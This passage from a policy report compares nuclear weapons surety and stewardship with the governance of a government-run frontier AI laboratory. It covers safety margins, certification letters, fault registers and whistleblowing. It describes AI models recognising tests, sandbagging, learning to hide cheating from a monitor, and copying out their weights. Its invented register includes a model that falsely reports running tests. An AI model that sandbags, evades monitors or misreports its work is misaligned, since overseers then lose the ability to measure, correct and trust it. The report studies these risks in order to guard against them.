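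Congress has since required NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year by 2030. NNSA plans to split the work between Los Alamos and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and has acknowledged that it will miss the date. Los Alamos made about 30 pits for the W88 between 2007 and 2011 and finished the first stockpile pit of the new programme in October 2024.

Opponents of the programme cite the 100-year estimate to argue that there is no hurry. Supporters can reply that replacement would take decades. Rocky Flats made most of today's pits between 1978 and 1989. If production reached 80 a year in 2035, replacing the pits in about 3,700 warheads would take until 2081, when the oldest would be 103. The estimate therefore leaves decades for research but doesn't make it safe to put off production indefinitely.

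### President Trump's order to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had instructed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time without a nuclear explosion. Within days the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said the order meant "systems tests" and "noncritical explosions".

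Other officials gave a different account. In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, confirmed that the United States would return to testing on an equal basis but ruled out huge atmospheric explosions (SpaceWar). Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference that month that the President had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. In May, Wright said there was no need for explosive testing but acknowledged that the President could choose it anyway (Salem (2026), in *Wright*).

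By October 2026 the order had not led to a nuclear explosion. On 30 September NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

The case for resuming nuclear testing depends largely on what rival countries are doing. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, supports it with official allegations of secret tests. If rivals are running small tests to improve their designs while the United States is not, they may gain an advantage that subcritical experiments can't match. Some officials in Trump's first term also saw testing as a way to pressure Russia and China in arms control talks.

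The evidence of cheating is mixed. The United States accuses China of a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that China calls the accusation "completely groundless". Kimball notes that monitoring data on the event are inconclusive. The analyst Tong Zhao takes the accusation seriously, partly because the site has been so active for years (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). US officials also disagree with one another. Senator Tom Cotton said that the CIA believes both Russia and China have tested, but Admiral Richard Correll said at his confirmation hearing to lead Strategic Command that neither had conducted a nuclear explosive test (The Washington Times (2025)).

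Even if the accusations are true, a return to testing would probably help rivals more than the United States. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, interviewed experts who expected other countries to resume testing too and use the chance to catch up. Ten more tests would add less than 1% to the American total of 1,054, but more than a fifth to China's 45. Kimball also fears that testing would do lasting damage to the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He would rather see technical measures at the old test sites to detect cheating. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the two governments were talking about something similar.

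The country also could not test quickly. NNSA must be able to carry out a simple test within 36 months, though the Heritage Foundation wants to cut that to six months (Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*). Members of Congress from Nevada have tried to make testing harder. Representative Dina Titus says that the 2026 defence act contains parts of a bill she wrote to block testing. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Horsford proposed in June, would require approval from Congress for testing.

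In their letters, the directors assess only whether the stockpile needs a nuclear test for technical reasons. A President can order one for political reasons, however confident the directors are. An AI laboratory should likewise expect that its certificates can inform a government of what is known about a model but can't make the government wait.

### A margin for a dangerous ability

The reference laboratory can run its model millions of times, but it can't run some tests, such as letting a novice build a deadly virus to find out whether the model's help is sufficient. Like the weapons laboratories, it has to use partial substitutes for these tests and draw conclusions from them about the event it must prevent.

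The laboratory could use QMU to organise that argument. Suppose, using invented scores, that it has 400 test questions about practical laboratory work with pathogens. Its experts set the danger threshold at 60% correct, the score at which they judge a model could give a novice serious help. The current model scores 40%, so the margin is 20 points. Chance could plausibly shift that score by about 5 points (two standard errors), and the experts think the threshold itself might be 5 points lower. The total uncertainty is therefore 10 points, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2, as in the warhead example.

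A laboratory could adopt an official rule based on the ratio of margin to uncertainty. For instance, a ratio above 2 might permit normal use, a ratio between 1 and 2 might require extra safeguards, and anything lower might mean treating the model as dangerous. This would improve on a threshold that ignores uncertainty, because a laboratory with poor tests would have a larger uncertainty and would have to act sooner.

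The danger line is the weakest number in the calculation. Weapons designers learned their limits partly from tests that gave much less yield than expected. AI developers have no series of catastrophes to learn from, so they can't work out in the same way how high a score is too high. The experts' 5 points are therefore an opinion about an opinion. A cautious laboratory would collect such estimates from several groups and use the lowest danger line that any of them could defend.

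A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. Testers can give it more time, better instructions, search tools or extra training on similar tasks. If a specialist team spent a month on this and raised the score to 50%, the margin would fall to 10 and the ratio to 1, though the model was the same. The earlier 5 points covered only luck in the choice of questions. Using four times as many questions would halve that uncertainty, but it would not show whether a better elicitation method exists. A thief or a hostile user might find one after the laboratory had stopped looking.

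### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a warhead, an AI model may behave better under inspection if it can tell tests from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript higher than the real-use transcript in 83% of pairs, compared with 92% for people. Today's models are far more capable, so the reference laboratory should assume that its model will often recognise a test.

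Recognising a test does no harm unless the model acts on it, for example by refusing dangerous requests only when it detects signs of a test. It might also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined whether testers could detect this. One team secretly trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed to detect those that imitated a weaker model.

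Extra training worked better. After a single correct demonstration, the sandbagging models consistently showed their full ability. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This hardly matters for QMU, because the laboratory needs to know the highest score the model can reach, not why it first scored lower. The laboratory should use the score after extra training in every margin calculation. The experiment used models that people had trained to underperform, and extra training might work less well on a model that learned to underperform by itself.

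If a model hides an ability completely, its true score could be anywhere above the measured one, so no multiple of a standard deviation covers this kind of error. The National Academies' distinction also applies, since a 10% chance that the laboratory has misjudged its model is a 10% chance that all 10,000 copies are dangerous at once.

### Margins that last for months

A margin on model capability can disappear between one annual report and the next, whereas the margin on a pit shrinks over decades. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them, and tracks the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

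At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. A certificate issued for a model with a 27-hour limit would still be in force when new models could manage 270 hours of work, or almost seven working weeks. In the pathogen example, if each month's new version gained 5 points, the ratio would fall from 2 to 1 in two months. The laboratory could set an expiry date as engineers schedule a new tritium bottle, though the rate of AI progress, unlike that of tritium decay, isn't known.

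Measurement also gets harder as models improve. METR had to create new, harder tasks to get as far as 27 hours, and it used only tasks with checkable answers. It reports that models are also getting better at work that is hard to score, which includes many of the abilities that worry governments, such as planning a long cyber campaign. A task that takes a person seven weeks also takes a lot of work to write, and comparing the model with ten people would use more than a year of skilled labour. By the time a test is ready, the next model may already be able to pass it.

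Weapons scientists have too few new measurements, but their old ones remain useful because the designs in the stockpile have barely changed. They can still check a 2026 simulation against a test record from 1985. The reference laboratory would produce more data in an afternoon than US nuclear testing did in 47 years, but much of that data would describe a model the laboratory was about to replace.

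### Safety cases when the margin runs out

QMU quantifies one part of a larger argument. OpenAI has begun to use safety cases to make the whole argument, though rigorous ones remain a long-term aim. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument that a developer could make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In a control argument, the claim is that monitoring and other barriers would stop a model that might otherwise be able to cause one. In a trustworthiness argument, the claim is that the model would not cause a catastrophe even though it could.

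The margin in the pathogen example supports an inability argument, which is the easiest kind to make and the first to stop working. OpenAI can no longer use one for hacking, because the company rates its latest models "Critical" in that field. Once a model is past the danger threshold, its developer has to rely on control or trustworthiness, and the evidence for trustworthiness is especially weak if the model can recognise tests.

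Control arguments can still make good use of QMU, because they involve quantities that don't depend on the model's honesty. Suppose the weights take up 200 gigabytes and the network hardware lets out at most one gigabyte an hour. Copying the weights out would take 200 hours, and the laboratory expects to detect and stop the attempt within 3, so the margin is 197 hours. Compression might halve the file, which removes 100 hours, and a slow response might add 20. The total uncertainty is therefore 120 hours, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is about 1.6. This calculation is much closer to one for a warhead than any test score is. Engineers can check the hardware limit directly and lower it to improve the ratio.

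A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been finished about a year and a half earlier. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. An AI laboratory that had gone several years without a serious accident would be prone to the same mistake.

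### Three practices to borrow

The annual letter, in which named directors sign their judgement, is worth copying because it gives them a fixed set of questions and prevents their superiors from editing the answers. At the reference laboratory, the director and the heads of safety and security could each sign a separate letter, so that any of them could disagree with the others. They would state how close the model is to each danger threshold, which tests they want but lack, and whether their tools are still good enough. The federal overseer would pass the letters unchanged to the President and Congress.

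A yearly letter would be too infrequent for decisions about models, so the directors should sign for each new model before the laboratory starts using it internally. The annual letter should cover the laboratory as a whole, including whether its tests are keeping up. If a weapons director refuses to vouch for a warhead, it stays in the stockpile while officials decide what to do, but a model should not run without a signature. This rule would put heavy pressure on the signers, all of whom work for the contractor, so the contractor should need the overseer's consent to dismiss any of them.

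**A standing team of challengers** is the easiest of the three practices to transfer. Los Alamos's red team includes people from rival laboratories, and Livermore's independent team has the right to see all the data and do its own experiments. The AI laboratory's challengers would need the same rights over the weights, training data and test results, and enough computing power to train the model further. They could come from the separate reviewing laboratory proposed earlier and, with clearances, from companies.

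The challengers' most useful task would be to test the evaluation team. Every few months they could train a copy of the model to hide a harmless skill, place it among the normal versions, and see whether the team discovered it. If the team missed three hidden skills out of ten, the laboratory would have evidence that its evaluations were much less certain than the team had assumed. A weapons red team can't run a comparable test, because it can't secretly damage a warhead and then explode it to check the inspectors' conclusions.

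**Recertification after every change.** Weapons engineers record each new part and assess whether it affects the warhead. Even an apparently harmless improvement can matter, as it did with Fogbank. An AI model changes much more often, whenever it is retrained or given new tools, a longer memory or wider permissions. If a full assessment took six weeks and the laboratory changed the model every week, it would have made six more changes by the time the assessment was finished.

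The laboratory would have to sort changes by size, running a full assessment after retraining or adding a major new tool and a short set of automatic tests after anything smaller. But small changes can add up. If only updates that raised the pathogen score by 3 points or more required a full assessment, ten updates of 1 point each would use up half the 20-point margin without triggering one. Testers should therefore compare each version with the last fully certified one, not with the previous week's.

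The laboratory could also follow the weapons programme more closely by keeping one certified version in service for a long time. Testers would have a year or more to study it, agencies would learn its faults, and old test results would stay relevant, as they do for a warhead. If METR's trend holds, the newest models after a year would be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as that version could. A health agency that summarises case reports could probably accept this gap, but an agency defending networks against attackers with newer models could not, so the laboratory would have to give it models studied for only a few weeks.

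## Getting known faults fixed

A laboratory that tests its products honestly will sometimes find a serious fault in one that is already in use. By the early 1970s, Sandia's engineers had worked out how to make a bomb much safer in a fire or crash, but the bombs already on alert aircraft lacked the new features. The last of the weapons that worried them most stayed on alert until 1990.

### From the Fowler letter to the Drell panel

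The safety department that Sandia set up in 1968 developed enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) within a few years. Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a high risk. He wanted to fit the new safety parts to four older types of bomb, and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

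On 1 February 1974, a colleague presented the plan to Sandia's top managers. According to Stevens, who ran the safety department, some were indifferent and others opposed it. Two vice presidents argued that modifying the bombs would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace them, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April, Fowler and Peurifoy asked Major General Ernest Graves, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons division, for support, but he gave none.

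Fowler put the warning in writing to Graves on 15 November 1974. He proposed that over the next ten years the government retire or modify seven types of weapon and replace four others with new designs. In the meantime, he wanted the Secretary of Defense to know the risk of keeping these weapons on aircraft ready to take off within minutes. He also wanted the commission to recommend limiting such alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

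Officials responded mostly with studies. Graves visited Sandia with Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who by then chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the weapons laboratories. They saw the burned circuit boards and, by Stevens's account, reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason". In May 1975 the Pentagon approved a joint safety study of the whole stockpile. Stevens thought the study's technical work was excellent, but the old weapons stayed on the aircraft.

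Peurifoy had much more success with new weapons, because they needed his approval. The journalist Eric Schlosser reports in *Command and Control* (2013) that Peurifoy refused to sign the release of any new bomb or warhead that lacked the safety parts. The first bomb designed around ENDS, a version of the B61, entered the stockpile in 1976. Sandia could only advise on weapons the armed forces already held. By mid-1985, its staff had given about 245 briefings to 2,200 people, about 800 of them from outside Sandia.

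On 15 September 1980, a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, caught fire with nuclear weapons aboard. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the long-time director of Livermore, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

By then the dispute centred on the short-range attack missile, a nuclear weapon carried by bombers. Fowler had included its warhead in his letter, and about 1,000 of the missiles were still on alert. In February 1988 Peurifoy wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of the Department of Energy's weapons programme, offering to brief the Nuclear Weapons Council, but received no reply. That summer Gordon Moe, a consultant the department had hired to review its safety management, used the missile as his main example. His panel concluded that "attention to safety has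 waned" and that the chance of an accident would stay unacceptably high until the department settled the open issues.

Early in 1989 Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, signed a letter about the missile. To stay on good terms with the people Sandia reported to, he softened the draft and sent the letter to Wade instead of a more senior official. He got no answer to that letter either. When Sandia's staff tried to raise the missile in the annual safety report to the President, officers on the staffs of both departments resisted.

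Peurifoy then had some luck. On 26 April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, visited Sandia and heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn asked whether James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, knew about the problem, and offered to raise it with him. Moe soon briefed Watkins. Peurifoy almost missed that meeting because one superior refused to pay for the trip and Sandia's new president, Al Narath, at first wanted him at a staff meeting instead. Narath had been one of the two vice presidents who opposed the plan in 1974.

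The Pentagon ordered another study. In spring 1990 the laboratory directors told Congress they were concerned, and on 25 May the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missiles on alert. In June the House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine weapon safety. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off alert bombers the same month, at first temporarily. The Pentagon's study had to express the risk as a probability, which Sandia's engineers had long thought impossible for hardware in a fire. But in July it too found the missile's safety inadequate.

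Cheney made the removal permanent in December 1990, and the Drell panel reported a few days later. It recommended ENDS and insensitive high explosive throughout the stockpile and criticised the government for leaving serious problems unattended for at least a decade. Stevens calls the 49-page report the first broad account of weapon safety that the public could easily read.

### Why it took sixteen years

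The armed forces had good reasons for caution. Alert bombers were meant to deter a Soviet attack, and a bomb couldn't contribute to that while it was in a workshop. Safety devices had also failed before. In the 1960s a safety mechanism in the Navy's W47 missile warhead proved so unreliable that the Navy had almost no confidence the warheads would work, and it had to replace them. Weaver reports that the Army resisted extra safety switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s because each switch was another part that could fail.

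Cost was a reasonable objection as well. The Defense Nuclear Agency warned that modifying old weapons would leave less money for new ones, which were generally safer. Schlosser cites an estimate of $360 million to modify the Air Force's two most widely used types of bomb, or roughly $100,000 per bomb. If an accidental nuclear detonation would have cost $100 billion (an invented figure), the work would have paid for itself if it reduced the chance of a detonation over the bombs' remaining service by 0.36 percentage points, or about one in 280.

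Nobody could show whether the real chance was above or below that figure. Sandia argued that an old bomb in a fire was unpredictable, which is a strong reason to worry but doesn't give a probability. The outcome therefore depended on who had the burden of proof, which in practice was the engineers. The missiles stayed on alert while they tried to prove their case.

The accident record made their task harder. As Weaver explains, no weapon had gone off by accident, so people could argue that existing practice worked. All but one of the 32 official accidents had happened by 1968, when airborne alerts ended. This was fair evidence that accidents had become rarer, but it gave little indication of how an old warhead would behave in the next one. By the late 1980s the Air Force could add that its fire protection was better and that the remaining old weapons would soon be retired. Sandia's managers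 had made much the same argument about retirement in 1974.

Divided custody was probably the biggest obstacle. The laboratories understood the fault, the energy department paid for changes to warheads, and the armed forces held the weapons and decided whether to accept a change. Changes could happen much faster under one owner. In the same years, a Sandia study that began in 1973 found that aircraft crashes on take-off and landing were the main danger when the energy agency moved nuclear weapons. The agency promptly stopped flying them and bought safer trucks, though stopping flights is much easier than rebuilding thousands of bombs. Stevens concluded that the best way to change military practice was to fix the civilian department's own operations first and then encourage the Pentagon to follow.

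Secrecy weakened the engineers' position further. Peurifoy later said he had not known about many accidents because he had no access to the reports. Voters did not know about the faults either, so they could not press for repairs.

The burned boards and the Fowler letter were necessary because they persuaded other engineers and made it impossible for officials to claim that nobody had warned them. But getting the missiles moved took a cabinet secretary, a congressional committee and a newspaper, all of which the Air Force found harder to ignore than Sandia. Stevens credits personal commitment, persistence, knowledge of how the system really worked, luck and a leak to the press, and he dismisses the idea that the laboratory directors settled the matter. He was on Peurifoy's side and admits that others may see these events differently, but the dates support him.

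In March 1989 Peurifoy had Sandia's lawyers examine whether the laboratory had warned the government properly over the years. Although they found that it had met all its formal obligations, the missiles were still on alert.

### A register with owners and deadlines

The reference laboratory needs a procedure that produces a decision about each known fault as well as a warning. It could keep a register that lists each fault with a named owner, a deadline, and a rule for how people may use the model until the fault is fixed. The table gives some invented entries.

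| Known fault | Owner | Deadline | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual phrasing gets the model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen | Head of model safety | 14 days | Only cleared biology teams may ask about pathogens |
| The emergency stop misses copies on one older cluster | Head of computing | 3 days | Nobody runs the model on that cluster |
| The model reports that it ran tests when it did not | Head of post-training | 60 days | A separate program reruns every test |
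| A health agency's copy lacks the latest filter | The agency's technology chief | 30 days | That copy has no access to live systems |

Each fault's owner must have the authority and money to repair it. The last fault belongs to the agency because the agency holds the copy. If the laboratory owned that fault, its staff would be in Peurifoy's position, responsible for a fault in something they did not control.

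Anyone who records a fault should be able to escalate it beyond the contractor without permission. The owner might have two days to accept or dispute the entry before it goes to the federal overseer, and after a week it would go to the safety board. If nobody answers in time, the affected use should stop. Wade could ignore Peurifoy's letter because the missiles stayed on alert without a reply, whereas this rule would have taken them off alert.

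An agency could reasonably object that an unanswered message should not shut down the defence of a government network, particularly if the sender was mistaken or malicious. The agency's head should therefore be able to keep the model running by signing an exception that states a reason and expires after perhaps 30 days. This protects readiness while making one senior person answerable for the risk.

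Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a related rule for training runs. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once, but the longer the halt lasted, the more senior the people who would have to approve it. This limits sabotage, but it also lets the run restart if a manager does nothing. For a fault already on the register, the laboratory should choose the opposite default, so that the run stays halted unless a manager approves a restart.

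For faults that can't wait two days, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills that aim for delivery in under ten minutes.

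The interim rule often matters more than the repair. Suppose a fault causes one harmful action in 100 million, which is about one a day at the laboratory's volume. If the repair takes 30 days, the laboratory should expect 30 harmful actions, or three if it confines the affected work to a tenth of the copies. Cheney's 1990 order restricted use, much as Fowler had asked in 1974. It needed no new hardware, so a Defense Secretary could have given it at any time in those sixteen years.

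Someone other than the owner should decide when a fault is closed. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch bad behaviour can reinforce it. A model trained to refuse one phrasing of a pathogen question may still answer another, so the laboratory's challengers should try many new phrasings before they agree that the repair worked.

The laboratory may decide to leave some faults unfixed. The Drell panel also questioned the Navy's W88 warhead, which has conventional high explosive and sits close to rocket fuel. The W88 is still in service with that kind of explosive. This may be a sensible choice, but a laboratory that makes a similar one should list the fault in its register as an accepted risk, with the name of the person who accepted it and a date for reconsidering it.

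A complete list of open faults would also help an attacker. The overseer and the board should see the full list, while the public could see how many serious faults are open and how old the oldest one is. If the government had published these figures for nuclear weapons in 1985, the public would have learned that some faults were more than ten years old, but nothing about how to defeat a safety switch.

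### OpenAI's dismissals and a formal dissent channel

A register works only if people dare to add to it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations.

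The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

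Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a disclosure rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens everyone else. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR did publish a detailed report on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had invited it in. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

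Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government AI project have a dissent channel modeled on a process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The channel would have to resolve disagreements, whereas some agencies' channels only make sure that leaders hear about them. A panel of three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews the concern. A surrogate can present the case to keep the dissenter anonymous, and the dissenter can appeal. The project's internal auditors could serve on the panel, and both civil servants and contractors' employees could use the channel.

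This would have suited Peurifoy well, because he had a technical claim that three competent people could have judged within months, and he did not want to go public. It would have helped the OpenAI researchers less, because their dispute was about how they had handled information. A manager could leave a dissenter's safety concern with the panel and still fire the dissenter under a different rule.

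The reference laboratory should therefore write down what staff may tell an outside evaluator. The contractor should also need the overseer's consent to dismiss an employee who has an open concern or is working with an evaluator. Some employees would file weak complaints to protect their jobs, so the panel should be able to reject those within days. In an emergency, the contractor could suspend someone's access at once and keep paying them while the overseer decided.

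Anonymity will often fail, because only four or five people may know about a particular fault. People who push hard for a fix can also suffer in ways that rules on dismissal don't cover. Moe was a vice president at a consulting firm that depended on military work, and Stevens reports that Moe's insistence on grounding the missile apparently displeased people in that field. Moe left the firm and took a master's degree in artificial intelligence, though he later returned.

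### How classification narrows whistleblowing

The three researchers could at least publish their side of the story, but someone at the reference laboratory who published classified test results could go to prison. US law generally protects disclosures of classified information only when they go to authorised recipients, such as an inspector general or certain members of Congress. A whistleblower may therefore have only a handful of people to tell, few of whom know much about AI.

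The government can also withdraw a security clearance, which ends a job that requires one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. A dissenter could therefore lose their job without anyone independent deciding whether the security concern was genuine.

A 2013 law gives contractors' employees some protection when they report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority connected with a federal contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". If a model breaks no rule, a warning about it would probably have to rely on the last category. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger is hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely the dangers are and when they might arrive. A leaking drum of waste is a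 specific danger, but a sign that a model may be hiding its abilities might not qualify. She mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. It is also untested whether existing law protects people who use a dissent channel at all.

Peurifoy reached a senator because one happened to visit. Staff at the reference laboratory should have a legal right to brief the congressional committees that oversee it, and those committees should employ cleared people who can follow the evidence. The laboratory could also classify less. It should keep model weights and the details of an attack secret, but it need not classify the fact that an emergency stop has been faulty for six months.

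### Why old models might stay in use

A laboratory can change software far faster than it can change a warhead. To modify 3,600 bombs, technicians have to open each one. Staff can add a new filter to every copy of an AI model on the laboratory's own servers within minutes, and remove it just as quickly if it causes trouble.

Faults inside the model take longer to fix, because the laboratory has to retrain it and then assess the result. Agencies may also resist replacing a model, because their staff will have learned how the old version behaves and built other software around it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Even the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

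Updates are harder to deliver to agencies that hold the weights on isolated networks. Someone has to carry each one in by hand, and an agency busy with a crisis will put it off. Stolen copies of the weights will never receive updates.

An old AI model may also be safer than its replacement. New warheads were usually safer than the ones they replaced, which strengthened the case for retiring old ones, whereas a new AI model is usually more capable, so its unknown faults could do more harm than its predecessor's known faults. A health agency that uses a two-year-old model to summarise reports may be right to keep it, as long as the register lists its faults and the restrictions still work.

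Supporting many old versions at once takes a lot of work, though. If the laboratory issued a version every month and agencies kept each for a year, 12 would be in service at once. A fault inherited from their common ancestor might need 12 separate repairs, which would take one team 24 weeks at two weeks each. With only two supported versions, the repairs would take four weeks. The laboratory should therefore limit how many versions it supports and give each a retirement date when it is issued. An agency that wants to keep a version longer should pay for its repairs, and the agency's head should sign to accept its unrepaired faults.

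## Differences between a warhead and an AI system that limit borrowing

Most of the practices tested so far needed changes before the reference laboratory could use them, because of the same few differences between a warhead and an AI system. Each difference undermines an assumption that weapons engineers make.

### An object that waits and a system that acts

A warhead in storage does nothing, so surety engineers start with a safe object and try to stop anything from changing its state. Natural hazards also don't adapt to the engineers' work. If a stronglink blocks one lightning strike, the next strike is no more likely to get past it.

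In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?* (2025), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman similarly writes that even the doomsday devices people feared in the Cold War were objects, not actors with a possible will of their own. Nuclear security therefore means controlling people, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

Training can produce a model that gets past a safeguard, even if the model has no will of its own. Suppose a model cheats 1,000 times in a week of training, and the monitor catches 990 crude cases and misses 10 well-hidden ones. If the laboratory penalises every cheat it catches, crude cheating might fall by 99%, to about 10 cases, while hidden cheating stays at 10. The model now cheats far less, but the monitor's catch rate has dropped from 99% to about 50%, although nobody has changed the monitor.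 An AI laboratory that trains a model against a safeguard therefore can't assume, as weapons engineers can, that the safeguard stays as good as it was when it was measured.

Rehman's contrast overlooks that surety has always had to deal with hazards that can think, such as thieves and disloyal staff. The laboratory should borrow mainly from the practices designed for people when it manages its agents, such as limits on access and checks by someone else. Screening transfers poorly, though, because a model has no life outside the laboratory to investigate, as a technician has debts and past jobs, and its 10,000 copies would all pass or fail together.

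### One guarded object and any number of copies

The armed forces protect a warhead partly by knowing where it is. If one goes missing, counting the warheads in the bunker will reveal the loss, and recovering the weapon ends the emergency. A thief can copy an AI system's weights file and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Recovering the thief's disk would not establish that the emergency was over, because there may be another copy.

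Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that intelligence agencies can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and scientists crossing a border, but little can stop an AI model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Users can also cheaply remove its guardrails by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on data they choose. A stolen warhead still has its coded lock inside, but a thief could fine-tune a stolen model in the same way, so the laboratory can't count on the model's trained refusals to remain.

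*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls this speed of diffusion the key difference between the two technologies. Recovery plans are therefore much less useful to a laboratory than to a weapons base, and prevention is more important.

Being able to copy a model does help with accident investigation. If a model misbehaves, investigators can restart an exact copy and run it through the same situation many times, whereas nobody can rebuild a burned bomb to see how the fire spread through it.

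### Rare use and constant use

A nuclear weapon's main job is deterrence, which doesn't require detonating it. Its safe state is also its normal state, so an open switch or a missing code rarely interferes with that job. An AI model is useful only while it runs. The Air Force could stand down one type of bomb for 12 weeks to fix a fault while other weapons continued to deter, but if the reference laboratory stood down its only model, all its customers would lose access at once and most would complain.

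The laboratory can't simply forbid dangerous uses either. Klyman and Piliero note that a civilian nuclear power programme can manage without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel for plutonium, the two processes that make bomb material. Inspectors can look for those processes. Safe and dangerous uses of an AI model can't be separated this way, because the same system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

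### Designs that last decades and models that last months

Weapons designs hardly change, so what engineers learn about them stays useful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) warns that the pace of AI makes it harder to copy the nuclear industry's practice of requiring approval before operation, though the paper still favours mandatory testing.

Stix and colleagues use a hypothetical to show how the pace might increase. They start from an estimate that AI methods become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer needs a third of the computing power to reach the same performance. They then suppose that AI researchers raise the yearly gain to ninefold. The developer would then make as much progress in six months as it previously made in a year. During a 12-week safety review, methods would become about 1.3 times as efficient at the old pace and about 1.7 times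 at the new one.

This was speculation when they published it in April 2025. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated, which suggests that something like it may have begun. However, METR measured performance on tasks rather than the efficiency of methods.

### Who can order a safeguard

Surety also depends on an owner with the power to impose it. The US government owns every American warhead, so it can set a requirement and refuse a design that falls short. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable on AI and nuclear risk with more than 60 people from government, industry and research. The participants emphasised that private companies do most AI research, for commercial purposes, which limits how far the government can steer it. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

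Existing government programmes don't close this gap. In December 2025 an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post rejected comparisons between the Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project. Companies such as DuPont also worked on the bomb, but the government owned the project. The writer argued that in Genesis the American state has gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". That seems fair, since the government depends on companies for its models and computing credits.

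### What government ownership would change

| Difference | What ownership could change | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts | Who sets its permissions and who watches it | Training could still teach it to evade a monitor |
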